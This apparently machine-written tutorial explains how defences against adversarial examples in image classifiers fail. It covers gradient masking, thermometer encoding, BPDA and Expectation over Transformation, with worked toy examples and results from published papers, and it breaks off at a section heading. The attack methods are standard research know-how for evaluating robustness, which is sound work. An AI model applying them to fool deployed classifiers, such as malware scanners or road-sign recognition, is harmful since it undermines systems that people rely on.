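# Gradient obfuscation and secret-key randomisation as defences against adversarial examples

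## How gradient attacks work and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see. Neural networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately can fail on nearly every photograph altered this way. This matters when someone gains from the mistake. For example, a malware author wants the scanner to pass a malicious file, and a saboteur might want a self-driving car to misread a road sign.

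Researchers have proposed many defences, but most have not lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of this to how hard it is to test defences well. Two groups of defences are especially easy to misjudge. Some make the classifier's gradients, which the standard attacks follow, useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Others train the classifier with a secret key, a fixed random choice that the attacker never sees, and count on the attacker being unable to compute the right gradients without it. Whether either approach works depends on what a gradient gives an attacker and what the attacker is assumed to know.

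### The perturbation budget

Let x be an image with pixel values from 0 to 1. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than the true label of x and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. D is a measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

The choice of D determines which changes an attacker may make. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and it stays small when many pixels each change a little. A few papers use ℓ0, the number of altered pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is about 0.031, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

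Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Finding the worst image within the budget exactly is usually intractable, so testers run the best attack available. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, which may be useless if the attack is weak. When an attack finds no adversarial example, testers can't tell from the score alone whether none exists or the attack searched badly.

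### Following the gradient

The loss L(θ, x, y) of a network with weights θ increases as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

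The simplest use of it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. These small changes can do a lot of damage because their effects add up. In a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixels, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784, so ε = 0.25 shifts the sum by 196m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made a simple linear classifier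 wrong on 99.9% of test digits and a deeper network wrong on 89.4%.

FGSM trusts the gradient at x over the whole distance ε, although the gradient may change direction on the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, puts the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For ℓ∞ that means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM and PGD as attempts to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every permitted change δ. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured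 that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture applies to attackers who have useful gradients, which a defence can remove.

The same paper used PGD as the basis of a defence, adversarial training, which generates PGD examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tested in the paper, a modest figure compared with those claimed for some other defences.

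The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives that label. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value that still produces the mistake.

### Masked and obfuscated gradients

All of these attacks stop working if the gradient carries no information. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They explained that this is a poor way to defend because it hides the directions in which the model is sensitive without removing the sensitivity, so an attacker can find those directions some other way. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial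 examples on it, and tries them on the target. This works because an input that fools one model often fools another. In a query attack, the attacker searches for adversarial examples using only the target's outputs.

Defensive distillation, the classic case, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. In early tests, it cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but succeeded when they ran it on an ordinary substitute network and used the resulting images against the distilled one. They suspected that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training images. Carlini and Wagner's attack later found adversarial examples on distilled networks for every image they tried.

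A one-pixel classifier shows the effect. It labels a pixel x "light" above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, using the linear score s = 2x − 1, where a positive score means "light". At x = 0.52, the score is 0.04 and its slope is 2. With a budget of 0.031, FGSM moves the pixel down to 0.489, where the score is −0.022 and the label is "dark". If the pixel first passes through a step function, g(x) = 1 if x > 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the score becomes s = 2g(x) − 1. The step is flat on both sides of 0.5, so the slope of the score at 0.52 is zero, and so is the gradient of any loss computed from it. FGSM then adds ε · sgn(0) = 0 and leaves the pixel unchanged, as would a thousand steps of PGD from the same point.

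0.489 is still an adversarial example, because the step function has not moved the boundary between light and dark. An attacker can find it in one gradient update by ignoring the step function and differentiating 2x − 1 instead. This is the idea behind Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, narrowed the vocabulary. Gradient masking covers any model whose gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples, including a network that merely learned during training to have gradients pointing the wrong way. Obfuscated gradients are the cases where the masking follows from the way someone designed the defence. They come in three kinds:

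- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence draws random numbers at test time and any single draw gives a poor estimate.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit on their way back through a very long computation.

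The one-pixel step function is an example of a shattered gradient. Attackers overcome stochastic gradients with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the claimed accuracy of adversarial training with PGD, one of the other two defences.

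Gradient masking can also occur outside these three kinds. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly soft labels instead of all-or-nothing ones, can mask gradients too, although nobody adopts it for that purpose. The paper uses a second, unmasked model to find the attack directions that the first one hides.

### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues gave four signs that a high score comes from masking. Each is a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient-based attack is working properly.

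An iterative attack such as PGD should do at least as well as a one-step attack such as FGSM, because it could imitate FGSM by taking one large step. If it does worse, its small steps have probably carried it to a local peak of the loss, where every nearby move lowers the loss, while FGSM's single large step passed over that peak. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attacker's objective at each step for one input, since the objective should improve nearly every time.

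If black-box attacks on a model succeed more often than white-box attacks, the model's gradients are misleading. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot do, and can also run any black-box attack. Papernot and colleagues saw this sign of misleading gradients in a network they had trained against FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. When they attacked it with a budget of 0.3, examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute network fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 and attacked with 0.4, the direct attack was stronger, as expected, succeeding 29.56% of the time compared with 10.30% for the substitute.

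An attack with no limit on perturbation size should reach 100% success, because it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If it doesn't, it has got stuck. A large finite budget can also reveal this problem. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, on which no classifier can do better than guess, so an attack that still fails at that distance is stuck too. This happens with the one-pixel classifier, where PGD stays at 0.52 however large the budget grows.

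Random search can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Random search uses no information about the model to choose these points, so on an image with thousands of pixels it should do far worse than an attack that follows the gradient. For the one-pixel classifier, random draws between 0.489 and 0.551 land on the wrong side of the boundary about 18% of the time, while the gradient attack never does.

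Every masking defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these symptoms. Finding none is weaker evidence than finding one. Carlini and colleagues warned that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass their whole checklist. They also noted that randomised models tend to defeat both query attacks and gradient attacks, so a tester who compares only those two on such a model may see nothing unusual.

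Authors still check whether their defences obfuscate gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed A3, a small module that rescales signals inside a network, and included an appendix to show that it does not obfuscate gradients. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200, and as they raised the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard bundle, the only query attack was the weakest, as expected if gradients are not obfuscated.

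The A3 module showed no sign of gradient masking in any of the checks, but its headline numbers still need careful reading. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with A3 kept 57.01% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, against 47.51% for the same kind of network without it. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the figures were 47.28% and 44.28%, so the advantage fell from 9.5 percentage points to 3. An adaptive attack, designed against the finished defence with knowledge of how it works, might lower A3's accuracy further.

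Apparent symptoms of obfuscated gradients can also occur when gradients are not obfuscated. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy by 92.0%, while a stronger attack of 100 steps cut it by 89.4%. They rejected obfuscated gradients as the explanation, partly because transfer attacks achieved nothing and partly because the stronger attack removed far more detections (89.0% against 29.0%). The attack was minimising the detector's total confidence rather than its accuracy, so accuracy was not quite the right measure for comparing the two versions.

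### What the attacker may know

A robustness figure means little until its authors say what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues listed what a defender might reveal or hold back:

- the network's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the random numbers that the defence draws at test time, or even the distribution they come from
- if the weights are secret, the right to send queries, and whether the answers include probabilities or only the top label.

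A keyed defence adds the key.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence is random, this attacker knows the distribution but cannot predict the individual draws. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals, though papers differ on how many queries the attacker can make and whether the attacker has the training data. Attacks can succeed even when queries return only labels. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model with 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples fooled the classifier, with a large perturbation budget of 0.3.

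"Grey-box" describes attackers between white-box and black-box, and authors use it loosely. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) use it for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the defence. In work on secret keys, it usually means an attacker who knows the design and the training data and lacks only the key. Papers on keyed defences also disagree about whether this attacker has the weights, which matters because someone with the weights can compute gradients through everything except the secret part. Athalye and colleagues declined to redefine the labels and asked authors to state separately each thing the attacker is assumed to have. They held that in a credible threat model, the attacker at least knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries. Such a threat model also sets no artificial cap on computing time, since a defence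 that only makes the attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

The assumption that the attacker knows so much comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography. It holds that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and a leaked design is hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to classifiers, requiring that the defender be able to replace any secret efficiently if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract any information about it by sending queries.

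Fresh random numbers drawn at test time qualify as an acceptable secret, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed secret can fail badly. If a defender adds the same hidden vector to the classifier's output scores every time, an attacker who knows roughly what the scores should be for one image can estimate the vector by subtracting those expected scores from the ones returned. A key introduced before training is better hidden, but it is harder to replace than a cipher's key because the classifier learned its weights under the old key and must be retrained.

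## Thermometer encoding: an input step that cannot be differentiated

Thermometer encoding is a fixed, published rule, with no secret key, for rewriting each pixel before it enters the network. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed it in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) as a simple change to standard networks and tested it on four datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10 they reported 79.16% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known, against 50.00% for the best earlier defence, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Athalye and colleagues later cut the accuracy under attack to 30% with a better attack.

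### The encoding

The rule turns a pixel value x between 0 and 1 into a list of l zeros and ones, where l is the number of levels. Entry k of the list is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A pixel of 0.66 is above the first six, so τ(0.66) = 1111110000. A pixel of 0.33 gives 1110000000. The ones fill up from the left as the pixel brightens, like the column in a thermometer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 in three colours), which become 30,720 zeros and ones. The network then trains on these in the usual way.

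Thermometer encoding was meant to break the network's linearity, which Goodfellow, one of the encoding's authors, had earlier blamed for adversarial examples. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel by a weight w, so a change of ε always moves the result by wε. After thermometer encoding, the layer has a separate weight for each level and computes w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + w_lτ_l. As the pixel brightens, this sum changes only at the thresholds between levels, in jumps that can have any size and either sign. An attacker can therefore move a pixel of 0.66 down to 0.629 or up to 0.691, the full CIFAR-10 budget in either direction, without changing its code.

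This leaves many pixels unprotected. Nine of the ten thresholds matter, since no pixel exceeds 1, and an attacker can push any pixel within 0.031 of one of those nine across it. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could change the code of about 56% of the pixels in an image (9 × 0.062). Adding levels increases that share.

The encoding does remove the gradient. Each τₖ is a step function like the one in the one-pixel classifier, with a slope of zero on both sides of its threshold. The network after the encoding is ordinary and has usable gradients for each zero and one in the code, but backpropagation multiplies them all by zero in the last step back to the pixel. The step functions that were supposed to break the linearity therefore also cause shattered gradients.

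PGD cannot run directly on such a network, so Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the discrete codes. They used seven steps of it to make the examples for adversarial training. Both the training and the headline accuracy therefore depended on how well LS-PGA found adversarial examples.

### Deriving BPDA

Write the loss of a defended classifier as L(g(x)), where g is the preprocessing step, and let z = g(x) be what the network receives. The chain rule gives

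∇ₓL(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The Jacobian, J_g(x), is the table of rates at which each output of g changes with each input. The attacker can compute the second factor by running the real g forwards to get z, then backpropagating through the network as far as z. BPDA replaces only J_g, because it is the only unusable factor.

Athalye and colleagues began with a special case. Many preprocessors try to clean an image and so return something close to what they received, which means g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of g should then be roughly that of the identity function, which is 1, and the formula becomes

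∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇_zL(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker cleans the image, computes the gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the uncleaned one. Researchers had already used this method, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with discrete parts. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the average over many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

The identity is no use against thermometer encoding, whose output has ten numbers for every pixel. The general form of BPDA allows any differentiable function ĝ that approximates g, at any layer of the network:

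∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ J_ĝ(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL(z), still evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker uses the substitute ĝ only to supply the Jacobian on the backward pass. If ĝ were also used on the forward pass, the network would receive intermediate values that did not occur in training, and its gradients there could be quite different from those at the real code. When Athalye and colleagues tried this, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. They also noted that BPDA can help with differentiable steps whose derivatives are a poor guide for the attack.

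For thermometer encoding, they chose the substitute

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which is zero below the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers the true code. (The paper has them rounded down, which would give ten zeros, but the slip does no harm because the attack uses only the slopes.) The slope is 1 for every threshold below the pixel and 0 for every threshold above it. The BPDA gradient for a pixel is therefore the sum of the network's gradients over the entries that are currently 1.

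A toy classifier receives one pixel through the ten-level encoding, computes s = 0.2 × (number of ones) − 1.3, and outputs "light" when s is positive. A pixel of 0.68 has six ones, so s = −0.1 and the output is "dark". The true slope is zero, so PGD would leave the pixel unchanged. Under BPDA, each of the six ones contributes 0.2 to the slope, for a total of 1.2, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With steps of 0.015, the first step reaches 0.695, where the code and s are unchanged. The second reaches 0.71, where the seventh entry switches on, s becomes 0.1 and the output changes to "light". The total change is 0.03, within the budget of 0.031.

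If the attacker also used the smooth substitute on the forward pass, the score would be −0.904 at 0.68 and −0.866 at 0.71. The attacker would think the boundary was still far away when the real classifier's prediction had already changed.

The toy classifier is an easy case because all its weights are equal. The substitute has zero slope at the next threshold up, so the seventh weight does not affect the BPDA gradient. If that weight were negative, the gradient would still favour brightening the pixel, and the score would fall. In a real network, some pixels will move the wrong way for this reason. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradients are still useful as long as g and ĝ are similar.

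BPDA requires the attacker to know g well enough to write down a ĝ. This is trivial for a published encoding, but keyed defences are designed to withhold that knowledge.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table below shows the results for the encoding with and without adversarial training. The last row is the figure Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training on an ordinary network.

| Model | Attack | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy |
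|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Encoding alone | BPDA | 0.015 | 1% |
| Encoding alone | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | Transfer | 0.031 | 67% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 0.031 | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | PGD | 0.031 | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable improvement over an undefended network. Even at half the usual budget, BPDA left only 1% of the images correctly classified.

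The adversarially trained version did worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA. They explain the fall to 30% by noting that adversarial training prepares a network only for examples like those it trains on, and LS-PGA supplied comparatively weak ones. A network without the encoding trains on PGD examples computed from true gradients. The encoding therefore weakened the training as well as the evaluation. Athalye and colleagues later said in a talk that adding a defence to adversarial training had also made it weaker in some other cases.

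Buckman and colleagues' paper contained one of the four warning signs, a black-box attack that beat a white-box one. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and tried them on the encoded one, whose accuracy fell to 67%. Their white-box attack, LS-PGA, had left it at 80%. The 13-point gap means that for at least 13% of the test images, an adversarial example existed that LS-PGA missed. On those figures alone, nobody could claim more than 67% accuracy under attack. BPDA lowered accuracy by another 37 points, to 30%, so the size of such a gap is a poor guide to how much robustness remains.

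Hashemi and colleagues bypassed the encoding without BPDA. Their target was again a CIFAR-10 network with both the encoding and adversarial training. They trained four substitute models and used those to generate adversarial examples, so they didn't need a derivative for the encoding, exact or approximate.

### JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

The identity form of BPDA was enough to attack two simpler input steps. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways of altering an image before classification. Two of these, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, involve no randomness. Bit-depth reduction rounded each pixel value to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels. JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, discarded fine detail. The reasoning was that both steps would remove adversarial perturbations because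 they remove small variations in pixel values.

That reasoning holds for an attacker who doesn't know about the rounding and makes adversarial examples on the bare classifier. It fails if the attacker includes the rounding in the forward pass and keeps only changes that survive it. The only remaining obstacle is the derivative of the rounding, which is zero almost everywhere for the same reason as in thermometer encoding. But the rounded value rises in steps from 0 to 1 as the pixel does, so its average slope is 1, and the attacker can use the derivative of the identity function instead.

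Athalye and colleagues attacked five transformations from Guo and colleagues' paper. They used the identity substitute against bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two more elaborate transformations, and EOT against random cropping and rescaling. The strongest of the five had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. On ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, the attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

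Tests of defences now routinely use the identity substitute. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes cleaning images by repeated optimisation. Its tests use the substitute because the clipping and optimisation steps have no convenient derivative, and they run up to 200 attack steps to make up for the approximation. *DIGN* (2026) describes a defence that adds noise and filters the image. Its BPDA test applies the filter on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75.81% under this attack and 75.69% under Square Attack, a query attack based on random search.

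The close agreement in *DIGN* is only modest support for the defence. The BPDA attack used only 20 steps and had no random start. It also switched the noise off while computing gradients, so its forward pass differed from the real defence's, although the final score came from the complete noisy version. Carlini and colleagues had warned that random models tend to hinder both gradient attacks and query attacks.

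### A 2026 classifier with a discrete step near the end

A discrete step can sit anywhere in a network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, puts one next to the final layer and states that the resulting model has obfuscated gradients.

The final layer of a standard classifier, known as a fully connected layer, receives a list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the image. It multiplies them by a set of weights for each class, and the class with the highest score wins. Wang argues that these scores react too strongly to small changes in the features. The alternative is to measure the distance from the features to a prototype, a typical list of features for each class. Distances react less, which helps against an attacker but makes it harder to tell similar classes apart. Wang's design, Hybrid Prototype Mixing, combines the two:

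1. The fully connected layer gives each image in a batch a provisional label, its highest-scoring class.
2. The model averages the features of images with the same provisional label, which gives a prototype for each class in that batch.
3. A small learned layer blends these with stable prototypes that the model built up during training, using the true labels.
4. Each image gets the class of the nearest blended prototype.

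The provisional label is the discrete step, because it changes only when a different class gets the highest score. To train the model, Wang uses the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard label in the forward pass and the gradient of the class probabilities in the backward pass. This is a form of BPDA that is already part of the model, so an attacker does not have to build one.

Wang argues that BPDA is not enough here because the gradient of the probabilities is a poor guide to how the hard label will change, and because the forward pass is discontinuous. One small attack step can switch a provisional label and shift the prototypes abruptly, so the gradient from before the switch is no longer useful. Replacing the hard label with a very sharp but differentiable function does not help the attacker, because its gradients are just as bad. An early version of the model, which used only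 the batch prototypes, had looked robust only because its gradients were poor, and adversarial examples made on the fully connected classifier broke it.

Wang therefore tested the final design with a "Mixed Surrogate Attack", which makes adversarial examples on two stand-in models with usable gradients and then tries them on the real one. The first stand-in is the fully connected classifier alone, and the attack on it tries to switch the provisional labels. The second is the whole design with class probabilities in place of hard labels on both the forward and backward passes. Wang also ran Square Attack on the real model, and took the lowest accuracy any attack produced.

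The second stand-in smooths the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues found to be a mistake with thermometer encoding. This is reasonable for one attack among several, because the real model's jumps would disrupt an iterative attack, but it would be poor evidence alone. Taking the lowest accuracy across the attacks is also more lenient to the defence than counting an image as lost when any attack breaks it, since different attacks can break different images.

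Wang added the module to networks that other researchers had trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it raised the strongest network's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to 91.9%. Three other networks gained 1.6 to 5.6 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the gains were 1.5 to 2.7 points.

Gains this small need a precise test, but Wang had limited computing resources. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, and 40 attack steps instead of the standard 100. They also left out one of AutoAttack's white-box attacks, which Wang considered too weak to matter. Wang estimates that these shortcuts raised scores by about half a point, but argues that the comparison is still fair because every model faced the same settings. This argument is not quite convincing, because the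 original networks have exact gradients, while an attacker has to use approximate gradients against the new ones. Forty steps could be enough against the original networks but too few against the new ones, which would make the new networks look more robust than they are.

Another of Wang's experiments, on ImageNet, is more reassuring. Removing the stable prototypes but keeping the hard labels cut the gain from 2.3 points to 0.1. If the hard labels had been blocking the attacks, that version should have looked robust too. So the discrete step probably doesn't produce the gain, though the gain is small enough that a stronger attack on the full design could still erase it.

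## Random resizing and random pruning: fresh randomness without a key

Thermometer encoding and JPEG compression treat an image the same way every time, so an attacker can run them exactly. Other defences draw new random numbers for every image, which makes the gradients stochastic. Two of the 2018 conference defences that Athalye and colleagues examined worked this way. One resized the image at random, and the other switched off random parts of the network. Attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of both to about zero, although the first published attack on the pruning defence contained a mistake that took two years to correct.

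### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels:

1. Pick a whole number r from 299 to 330 at random and resize the image to r by r.
2. Place it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.

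The classifier needs no retraining. On images that it already labelled correctly, it kept between 97.3% and 99.3% accuracy, depending on the network.

An image of side r fits into the frame in 332 − r horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. The number of possible patterns is therefore

33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528.

A secret key with so few possible values would be less than 14 bits long. The paper gives the whole distribution, so only the draw itself is secret.

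Xie and colleagues expected the defence to work because iterative attacks tune each pixel of a perturbation to the exact network they run on. Their experiments supported this. Carlini–Wagner examples made on an undefended Inception-v3 network cut its accuracy to 0%, but the randomised version classified 96.9% of the same images correctly. Even a shift of one pixel made a large difference. In one test, the image could be placed in only four positions, and the attacker tuned each perturbation to three of them. Accuracy was 0.8% on those three and 70.2% on the fourth.

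Their strongest attack tuned each perturbation to a fixed set of 21 patterns, using five sizes placed in the corners and the centre of the frame. One of the sizes was 331, which the defence never draws, so the set covered only 20 of the 12,528 real patterns. On Inception-v3, the randomised classifier kept 62.9% accuracy against Carlini–Wagner and 81.3% against DeepFool, both iterative attacks, but 32.8% against one-step FGSM with a budget of 10/255. A one-step attack beating iterative ones is one of the four warning signs, but it is weaker evidence here because the two iterative attacks look for the smallest change that works, which leaves little margin for patterns outside the set.

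Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attack on all the patterns at once would be stronger, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and added that it "may not even converge". Combined with a form of adversarial training, the defence came second of 107 entries in a 2017 contest. The combination scored 0.924, while the adversarial training alone scored 0.773.

### Why one draw misleads the attacker

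A two-pixel image shows how the gradient from a single draw goes wrong. The defence places the image at random at the left or right end of a row of three slots and fills the empty slot with zero. The classifier multiplies the slots, from left to right, by −1, 3 and 1, adds the results, subtracts 1.45, and outputs "light" if the score is positive. With pixel values of 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.05 in both positions, so the classifier correctly outputs "light".

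In the left position, the score has slopes of −1 and 3 for the two pixels, so an attacker who wants to lower it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. In the right position, the slopes are 3 and 1. The average of the two gradients is 1 and 2, which means darkening both pixels. With a budget of 0.031, the scores are:

| Change to the two pixels | Score on the left | Score on the right |
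|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| +0.031 and −0.031 (gradient from the left position) | −0.074 | 0.112 |
| −0.031 and −0.031 (average gradient) | −0.012 | −0.074 |

The perturbation tuned to the left position works well there, but makes the classifier more confident of the correct answer if the image lands on the right. The perturbation tuned to the average over both positions is less effective on the left but still fools the classifier in both.

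### Deriving Expectation over Transformation

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) applies the same averaging to a real classifier f. Let t be a random transformation with distribution T. The attacker looks for an image x′ within the budget that has a high loss on average over the draws:

J(x′) = E_{t∼T}[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

For random resizing, this expectation is a sum over 12,528 patterns, each loss multiplied by the pattern's probability pᵢ. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities are constants, so

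∇J(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y) = E_{t∼T}[ ∇L(f(t(x′)), y) ].

The gradient of the expectation is the expectation of the gradient. The attacker can therefore estimate it by drawing k transformations, backpropagating through each one and the classifier, and averaging the k results:

∇J(x′) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x′)), y), with t₁, …, t_k drawn from T.

The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It depends on how much the gradients vary from draw to draw, so adding more patterns of the same kind does not by itself increase it. The attacker also takes new draws at every step, which prevents the overfitting to a fixed set that occurred in the 21-pattern attack.

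The derivation assumes that the probabilities do not depend on the image, which holds for random resizing but not for the pruning defence below.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), four months before the resizing paper appeared. They wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier when photographed from many angles, and they 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also tested 1,000 flat images, tuning each perturbation to work under random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of new random transformations. The resizing defence does little besides rescale and shift the image, so there was already good evidence that an EOT attack on it would converge.

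### Resizing under the averaged attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defended Inception-v3 with EOT and reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, from the 32.8% reported in the original paper. Their ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (about 0.039) used for the earlier figure. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image on all 10 random draws. A perturbation that fooled the classifier on 90% of draws would pass that test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so these perturbations must have worked on nearly every draw.

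Each attack took 1,000 steps with 30 draws per step, or 30,000 gradients. Using all 12,528 patterns at every step would have taken more than 12 million. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later found, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), that even 30,000 was excessive. They repeated the attack, which Xie and colleagues had considered impossible, with 200 steps and one draw per step, or 200 gradients, and it still succeeded on every image. Because the steps are small and each uses a new draw, plain PGD averages over the draws across steps.

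*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* also relied on random draws hidden from the attacker, and called randomness "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Of its two preferred transformations, total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with them, while image quilting replaces each small patch with one chosen at random from the ten most similar patches in a database of clean images. The attacker in those tests had the trained network but not the transformations applied at test time. Guo and colleagues reasoned that this attacker would need one perturbation that worked for the entire distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image.

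Attacking a wider distribution of transformations is harder, and the turtle experiments confirmed that it generally requires a larger perturbation. But the extra difficulty was too small for either transformation to work as a defence. Both are random and lack usable derivatives, so Athalye and colleagues attacked them by combining EOT with the identity form of BPDA.

### Stochastic activation pruning

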